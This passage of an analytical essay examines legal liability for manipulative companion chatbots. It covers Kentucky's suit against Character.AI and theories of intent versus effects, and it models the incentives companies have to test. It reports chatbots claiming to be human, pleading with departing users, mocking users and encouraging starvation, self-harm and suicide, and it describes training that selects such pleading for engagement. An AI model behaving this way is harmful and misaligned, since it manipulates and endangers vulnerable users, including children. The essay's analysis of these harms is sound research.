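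The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the design "intentionally deceives" users into thinking a chatbot is a real person. To show purpose, the complaint quotes what it calls the company's marketing: "Characters are good at pretending to be real." But the footnote leads to a help page for users who suspect that a person has taken over the chat, where the line reassures them that they are talking to software. The line still helps Kentucky's case because it shows that the company knew characters sometimes claimed to be human. The company responded with help pages and disclaimers, which a character could contradict a moment later.

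To show what the founders knew, the complaint cites their years at Google, where they worked on a conversational model called LaMDA. In June 2022 a Google engineer publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient, and according to the complaint, Google then decided not to release it because of unresolved safety concerns. The complaint alleges that the founders left "despite that knowledge" and immediately started Character Technologies, but it also says they founded the company in 2021. They therefore can't have known about the controversy when they left Google, though they would have known about it when they launched Character.AI in September 2022.

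In an April 2023 interview, Shazeer said that large companies worry about launching products that can say anything, and that he had wanted to build this one and "launch as fast as we can". His remarks concern the general danger that a language model will say something bad. A person can know about that danger without expecting the model to put emotional pressure on children, though a jury might well take the remarks as indifference to risk.

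On 7 October 2026 Kentucky filed an unredacted version of the complaint. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several conversations from 2025. One chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended starvation, and another encouraged a person who was thinking about self-harm. The characters' creators may have asked for cruelty, or a user may have provoked it. An investigator would need the full conversations and the character descriptions to find out.

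An email that a user sent to the company's help centre in March 2025 is more useful for proving knowledge. The user reported that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked them as mentally ill and suggested suicide. The email shows when the company was notified, but not who read it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company's records also showed more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. This is very good evidence that the company knew children used the product, but it doesn't show what the company knew about how characters treated them.

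None of the passages in these reports is an instruction to manipulate, a reward definition, an A/B test or a launch approval. Kentucky, like the states suing OpenAI, still has to connect what the chatbot did with what someone at the company wanted or knew.

### The company's defence

Character.AI has said that it prioritises its users' safety. It can point to its disclaimers, its content filters and its decision to end open-ended chats for under-18s on 24 November 2025. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried the platform in October 2026 and couldn't reproduce the behaviour. That supports the company a little, but one reporter's session with a changed product is poor evidence of how the platform behaved in 2025, or of what it still does rarely.

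The company's ban on open-ended chats for minors shows that it could have acted sooner. In October 2024, a mother sued the company, blaming her son's death on a character's emotional hold on him. A second suit followed in Texas that December. In April 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media warned that the characters were designed to create emotional bonds without effective guardrails. The company kept open-ended chat available to minors for 13 months after the first lawsuit.

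We would call the emotional dependence in those chats a retained side effect during that period, because the people who decide what a company ships would hear about a lawsuit over a child's death. Our confidence is low, because a lawsuit is only an allegation and the company was adding protections for teenagers in the meantime. If its own tests showed that the protections worked, it hadn't chosen to keep the behaviour. The public evidence is too thin for a finding about the period before October 2024. It is also too thin for one about the pleas at goodbye at any date, since neither Garcia's allegations nor the reported passages show that anyone at the company knew about them.

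### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky filed the unredacted complaint. The company's statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cites "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and says the platform will close if no suitable buyer appears. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. A year earlier, Disney had demanded the removal of its characters from the platform, alleging that some chatbots were sexually exploitative.

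Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They wrote that the company had marketed its product as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". No court has tested this accusation, which comes from a document meant to protect the states' position in a sale. Only Kentucky had sued the company, and the states said they had tried and failed to agree on terms with it before the bankruptcy filing.

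A bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits, but regulators can usually keep enforcing consumer-protection law, even if they have trouble collecting a penalty. Kentucky has also sued the two founders, who aren't part of the bankruptcy, so the case could still produce a ruling on what they knew.

The greater danger is that evidence will be lost. The states want any buyer to meet conditions such as better age checks, limits on minors' open-ended chats and the removal of characters that pose as therapists. They also want every user to have the chance to delete their data before a sale. That is a reasonable privacy measure, but old chats may be the only record of what earlier versions of the model wrote. The conditions that Bot Mutiny lists don't include preserving the models, character descriptions, prompts or reward settings. An investigator should ask the bankruptcy court to have copies kept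 under seal before a buyer retrains the model or the company shuts it down.

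## Should liability depend on whether the manipulation was designed?

Statutes differ on this question, and scholars disagree about what the law should be. Some would hold a company liable for what its chatbot does to users, regardless of intent. Others think that manipulation requires intent, or that the law shouldn't punish people without it. A compromise would make the company pay for the harm in any case and add penalties if it knew about the behaviour. Under another approach, the company is at fault if it failed to look for the behaviour and correct it. A company that wrote pleas into its system prompt would probably be liable under all of these rules, so the choice between them matters most for side effects that the company didn't notice.

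### Liability for effects

In *Deception by Design* (2020), written before most people had used a chat assistant, Willis argued that companies could now deceive customers without anyone intending it. Businesses already let software choose their adverts, prices and cancellation screens based on what earns the most. She wrote that if deception is profitable and profit is the software's only goal, the software will inevitably deceive.

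American law on deceptive practices mostly doesn't require intent. But Willis points out that records showing an intent to mislead are still powerful evidence, and if software chose the wording, there may be no such records. An expert can also show an advert to a sample of consumers and count how many it misleads, but that is little use if the software showed it only to a few people, each when they were most likely to respond.

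She would therefore have courts start from what customers believed. If customers bought something under a false belief about an important fact, the court would presume that the business that profited had caused the belief, unless the business could point to another source. She would also treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair, wherever the confusion came from. This approach would suit chatbots, which word every conversation differently. Suppose a survey shows that a third of a companion app's subscribers think cancelling will erase their other purchases. A regulator wouldn't have to find the sentences that misled them, and the company would have a reason to train its model to leave users with accurate beliefs.

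The proposal doesn't cover a chat assistant that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" to a user who knows she is talking to software. Willis leaves aside manipulation that doesn't deceive, because "we lack societal consensus on where to draw the line".

Hurwitz (2020) is warier of new rules. In *Designing a Pattern, Darkly*, he argues that the worst dark patterns almost certainly break existing consumer law, so regulators should use that law first and otherwise let designers and the market develop better practices. Willis also wants courts to work with existing law, so the two differ less than they seem to. The market may well correct tactics that users resent, such as begging, but companies have little market incentive to remove "I want to say one more thing", which worked best in the study by De Freitas and colleagues and hardly bothered people.

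In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that a company could escape liability by giving a job to software that has no intentions. They argue that replacing a person with a program shouldn't lower anyone's duty of care. If a company would be liable for a telephone agent who begged lonely customers not to cancel, it should also be liable for a chatbot that does the same.

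They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and that courts hold the people who design and run it to an objective standard, usually reasonable care. The presumption covers many more results than the precedent they cite, which treats a person as intending a result if she knew it was certain or substantially certain to follow. An unnoticed side effect would count as intended whenever a careful company would have foreseen it, though it seems more accurate to call that carelessness.

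Ayres and Balkin also answer the main argument for requiring a guilty mind, which is that people who fear liability will also avoid lawful speech. The US Supreme Court relied on this argument in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats. They reply that a program has no liberty to protect and that fear of liability cannot silence it. That is true of the program, but its makers can still become too cautious. A company that might have to pay for any affectionate reply could make its assistant cold, and some ChatGPT users felt they had lost a friend when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Ayres and Balkin respond that American law doesn't excuse a speaker who knowingly defames someone just because the audience wanted to listen. This may settle the constitutional point, but it leaves open how much warmth we should give up to prevent manipulation.

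### Liability for intent

Many philosophers include intent in their definition of manipulation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Robert Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to define it. On that account, a manipulator intentionally influences someone's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an early version of Noggle's account, in which the manipulator tries to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. For example, a person who guilt-trips someone tries to make her feel guilty when she has no reason to.

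The same article explains why intent might matter morally. According to the philosopher Massimo Renzo, a manipulator uses another person's ability to reason as a tool for his own ends. If nobody at a company thought about how its chatbot responds when users say goodbye, nobody there used a user's reasoning in this way. The chatbot may still have harmed her, as a faulty heater might, and the company may owe her money, but a court that called the company a manipulator would be accusing it of something nobody there did.

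Intent also helps to separate manipulation from ordinary friendliness. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is pervasive in human life and often harmless or even valuable, especially in courtship. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of "You promised to give it to me!", which could be a guilt trip or a fair reminder even though the words are the same. A companion chatbot that says it enjoyed the evening may keep a user talking for another five minutes, and a rule based only on effect might treat this like a scripted plea to stay.

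Requiring a bad purpose can also make laws against trickery fairer by giving people notice, as Klass (2012) explains in *Meaning, Purpose, and Cause in the Law of Deception*. Legislators can't list every trick in advance, so these laws tend to be vague, and people may not know that they are breaking them. In an 1813 English case, a seller kept a ship afloat so that the buyer wouldn't see its rotten hull. If the seller had left it in the water only because the dry dock was full, Klass says, this would not have been concealment. The purpose makes the act wrong, and a person who acts with that purpose can hardly complain that he had no warning. Klass also discusses Samuel Buell's similar account of criminal fraud, in which prosecutors look for signs that the defendant knew he was doing wrong.

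The same reasoning favours leniency towards honest mistakes. The people at OpenAI who added the thumbs-up signal may have hoped to make ChatGPT more helpful. If the law punished them the same way as someone who scripted guilt trips, it would ignore a difference most people consider important.

Legislators can also give notice by writing precise rules. Klass's example is a New York law under which a business can rely on a printed consumer contract in court only if the type is legible and at least 8-point. The law applies whether or not the drafter wanted to hide anything, and every drafter can measure the type. Washington's forthcoming rule on chatbots that simulate distress when a child tries to leave is nearly as clear. The argument from notice is much stronger against a general ban on "manipulation".

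Some philosophers also deny that manipulation requires an intention to mislead or harm. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about how, and that the manipulator needn't be aware of this aim. Kate Manne imagines a woman whose lavish gifts make her relatives feel guilty for neglecting her, though she never consciously intends this. If Baron is right, managers who trained a chatbot to lengthen sessions without caring how it did so come close to being manipulators in the full sense.

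Under Klenk's own test, indifference, influence is manipulative if someone aims at an effect and chooses the means for some reason other than showing people good reasons to act. He applies this to businesses that let A/B testing software install the winning design automatically. The owner may only want sales, but if the winner is a dark pattern, we can say the owner acted manipulatively. The test would also cover a chatbot that learned to plead because pleading prolonged sessions.

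Klenk's test describes engagement training well, but it is too broad to settle liability by itself. A job applicant also chooses a good suit for its effect, and Klenk agrees that this doesn't look like manipulation. A court would need another element, such as harm, to distinguish engagement training from wearing the suit.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that financial regulators in the United States require market manipulation to be intentional, while those in the United Kingdom do not. The paper adds that removing the intent requirement is difficult, particularly in criminal law.

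### Whether a chatbot can have intent of its own

If the law requires intent and no employee intended the manipulation, one response is to look for intent in the AI system. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They wanted to distinguish systematic manipulation from manipulation that occurs by chance. They also discuss more exact definitions, including one by Henry Ashton, based on criminal law. It has four conditions, which we can apply to a chat assistant's plea when a user says goodbye.

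| Condition | For a chatbot's plea to stay |
|---|---|
| The system could have acted otherwise | Met, since it could have said "Take care" |
| It can observe whether the result occurs | Met during the conversation, because the user either replies or doesn't |
| It foresees that the action will cause the result | Unclear, because no one can reliably read a model's expectations |
| The result benefits the system | Perhaps in training, if longer sessions raised its score, but a released model may no longer receive a score |

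The last two conditions are the hardest to establish. Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model's representation of the world is implicit, so investigators can't simply look up its expectations or goals.

Another approach they describe is to check whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. With the company's help, an auditor could repeat the training with simulated users who leave at once when the chatbot begs. If the new model never begs, the original training had selected begging for its effect on users. That would be useful evidence about the reward, but not about what the staff wanted.

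Carroll and colleagues conclude that it is hard either to include intent in a definition of AI manipulation or to leave it out. There is no agreed way to measure a system's intent, so a definition that requires it is difficult to apply. But a definition that leaves intent out might cover a model that tried something harmful once during training, almost by accident. They also write that they are "emphatically *not* absolving designers", whose responsibility doesn't depend on what the system intended.

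Other writers would let courts attribute intent to a system without looking inside it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intent from the intention of the designer or the user, the purpose of the product, or the foreseeable effect. Using the designer's intention adds nothing to existing law, and imputing intent from foreseeable effects amounts to basing liability on effects. Gervais and Nay would have courts weigh several factors to decide when to attribute intent, without making the system a legal person, and they apply this approach to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider. Their approach might help a bereaved family whose claim requires intent, but if the law is going to hold the company responsible anyway, it would be simpler to drop the intent requirement for companies that deploy AI.

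### Compensation for effects and penalties for knowledge

Contract and tort law have long graded the consequences of a false statement by the speaker's state of mind. Klass describes the American rules for two parties to a contract. If the speaker lied or was reckless about the truth, the other party can sue for deceit and may receive punitive damages. If the speaker was only careless, the other party can recover their losses. If the speaker made an important false statement innocently, the other party can still cancel the contract.

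The same scheme would work for chatbots. Suppose a companion app tells users that cancelling will erase their purchases. If the company couldn't reasonably have known, it would refund anyone who kept paying because of the claim. If it carelessly failed to notice, it would also compensate them for their other losses. If it knew and kept the behaviour, it would pay a penalty as well. Many statutes already work roughly this way, although few have all three steps.

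The scheme answers much of the argument from blame, because the company compensates the people it harmed and the court condemns only those who knew. But Klass notes that grading works for false statements because a court can establish that a statement is false before it considers anyone's state of mind, whereas concealment is wrongful because of its purpose. A chatbot's plea to stay may be more like concealment. If so, a court has no established wrong to grade unless the law defines the plea precisely or a regulator can prove its harmful effect.

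Software also makes the top grade harder to prove. Ayres and Balkin discuss copyright, where infringement requires no intent but wilful infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work. A language model can't infringe wilfully, so they would consider whether the people behind it acted reasonably. The top grade is easier to prove for a retained side effect, because someone chose to keep it.

### Liability for failing to test and correct

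Ayres and Balkin support this position as much as the first, because their objective standard is usually reasonable care. They treat a language model that defames people as a badly designed product and list what its designers should do:

- choose the training material with reasonable care
- filter harmful output
- test thoroughly for risks
- keep updating the system as new problems appear
- warn users, although a warning doesn't excuse a careless design

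Ayres and Balkin wrote about defamation, but nearly all of what they say applies to manipulation. A careful developer of a companion app would check its training examples for tearful farewells, test goodbyes before each release and retest them after each fix. They would also divide responsibility according to each company's role. If one company supplies the base model and another adds the character, only the second can test the finished product, so it should bear most of the duty to test goodbyes.

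The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in December 2023, shows how a legislator could write a liability rule that doesn't depend on intent. It would have made people strictly liable for certain securities violations, with no need to prove a guilty state of mind, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Under such a rule, a defendant would have a strong reason to keep its test results, since it would need them to show that it had taken those steps.

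This position also has support in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the possibility that an algorithm counts as manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. On this view, a person is still to blame, even if nobody planned the manipulation.

In *Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design*, Gunawan, Hartzog and colleagues (2025) would hold companies to a standard of loyalty, which is stricter than care. They call it disloyal to use the power of design to a vulnerable person's detriment, and they borrow from laws that forbid trustees and others from serving themselves at the expense of people who rely on them. Loyalty is an appealing standard for companion apps, which invite users to confide in them. However, almost every company earns something from longer use, so a court would still have to decide when that use became detrimental.

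The main objection to a duty of care is that a company can meet it by passing the usual test, even if its chatbot manipulates a small group of users whom the test leaves out. Williams and colleagues found that standard benchmarks often missed harmful behaviour of this kind. Users whom the company harmed despite taking reasonable care would also receive no compensation.

### How each rule affects testing

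A company's decision to test may depend on which rule applies. Suppose a companion app's maker thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model pleads with departing users. If it does, the pleading will cause $100 million of harm. A test costs $2 million and catches the behaviour 60% of the time, and a fix costs $10 million. These numbers are invented.

Under an effects rule, the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew. If it doesn't test, its expected cost in millions of dollars is:

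0.30 × 100 = 30

If it tests, it pays for the test, for the fix when the test finds something and for the harm when the test misses it:

2 + 0.30 × (0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 100) = 15.8

Testing nearly halves the expected cost, so the company tests.

Now suppose the company pays only for harm it knew about. If it tests and finds the pleas, it will fix them, since leaving them would cost $100 million. If the test misses them, it owes nothing. Testing therefore costs:

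2 + 0.30 × 0.60 × 10 = 3.8

The company prefers not to test, because not testing costs it nothing and saves it $3.8 million. But the expected harm to its users then rises from $12 million to $30 million. The doctrine of wilful blindness probably wouldn't help the users, because it requires the company to believe the behaviour is highly probable, and the company thinks the chance is only 30%.

A duty to test would change this. For example, a company that skips the test could have to pay for all the resulting harm, while one that tests and fixes what it finds would owe nothing more.

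| Rule | Company's expected cost without testing | Company's expected cost with testing |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for effects | $30 million | $15.8 million |
| Liability only for known harm | $0 | $3.8 million |
| Liability for failing to test | $30 million | $3.8 million |

The company now has a stronger reason to test than under the effects rule, but users bear the $12 million of expected harm that the test misses. A user may also have to prove that a test would more likely than not have prevented her injury. She can do so if the test catches 60% of cases. If the best available test caught only 40%, she would probably fail, and the company would have little reason to run it. A regulator could avoid this problem by fining companies for not testing, whether or not anyone was hurt. If the regulator discovered only one in ten missing tests, the fine would have to exceed $38 million to make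 testing worthwhile.

An effects rule has one clear advantage over a duty to test, which is that it can lead a company to buy a better test without being told to. Suppose a better test costs $5 million and catches 90% of cases. Under the effects rule, buying it reduces the company's expected cost from $15.8 million to $10.7 million. Under the duty to test, buying it raises the company's cost from $3.8 million to $7.7 million, so the company will buy it only if a court or regulator knows that the test exists and requires it. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) showed that strict liability, which is an effects rule, leads people to learn as much about the risks they create as society would want.

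### Where the sides really disagree

Supporters of an effects rule have to show that a court can measure harm without considering intent. Courts can often do this for false beliefs and lost money. Klass describes an FTC study that gave about 800 recent mortgage customers one of two disclosure forms and counted how many questions they answered correctly. An unwanted hour with a companion app is harder to measure, because someone has to decide how the user would have spent it otherwise and whether that would have been better. Carroll and colleagues point out that the choice of comparison involves a value judgement. One method they discuss is to ask users how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. If a survey run by someone other than the company found that most users of a companion app wanted to spend half an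 hour a day on it but spent two hours, this would be evidence of harm whoever was responsible.

Companies also have less incentive to test when harm is hard to measure. In the example, the effects rule makes testing worthwhile only if the company expects to pay at least $21 million of the $100 million in harm. It may expect to pay less because users can't prove their losses or never sue, or because it doesn't have the money. A duty to test, backed by fines, doesn't require anyone to add up the harm.

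Proof of intent can justify acting even when the effect is small. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, begging kept people only 26 seconds longer than a plain farewell. Few courts would award damages for that, but a regulator could reasonably object to a company that set out to make people feel guilty. Proof of intent doesn't make harm easier to measure, however, because a script telling a companion chatbot to sound hurt doesn't show how many users lost sleep.

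People also disagree about how easily companies can prevent side effects. If prevention is easy, even an accident suggests carelessness, and the argument about honest mistakes is much weaker. The evidence so far is mixed. Flourish produced no pleas in 200 goodbyes, and OpenAI finished rolling back its April 2025 update within about a day. But when Williams and colleagues tried to train out harmful behaviour aimed at a few vulnerable users, adding large amounts of safety data reduced it only a little. We would therefore expect companies to prevent pleas at goodbye, which anyone can test for in an afternoon, but we would be more forgiving about manipulation that appears with only a few users.

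An effects rule can also be harsh when prevention is hard. Suppose the best test in this example catches only 10% of cases. The company should still run it, since its expected cost falls slightly, from $30 million to $29.3 million. But $27 million of that is for harm the test would miss. Supporters of the effects rule would answer that the company chose to release the product and earns money from it, so it should bear the loss instead of its users. Supporters of an intent or negligence rule would call this punishment without fault, although compensation isn't really punishment.

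The last dispute is whether penalizing companies for knowing about manipulation discourages them from testing for it. It clearly can if companies are liable only for what they know about, as the comparison between $3.8 million and nothing shows. Under a graded rule, a company also pays for harm it didn't know about, so it can't escape liability by not testing. If it can fix everything it finds, the penalty for knowledge never applies and testing remains worthwhile.

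Fixes are often partial. Suppose the $10 million fix removes only 80% of the pleas and leaves $20 million of harm. If the company must also pay a penalty for knowingly leaving that harm, testing costs $19.4 million plus 18% of the penalty, while not testing still costs $30 million. A penalty above about $59 million therefore makes not testing cheaper again, even though the company would have fixed most of what it found.

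A legislator could avoid this by penalising companies only for keeping a behaviour they could reasonably have removed. The company in the example would still compensate users for the remaining $20 million of harm, but it would owe no penalty if it had done what it reasonably could. A company that found the pleas and left them in after seeing that more users were returning would owe the full penalty.
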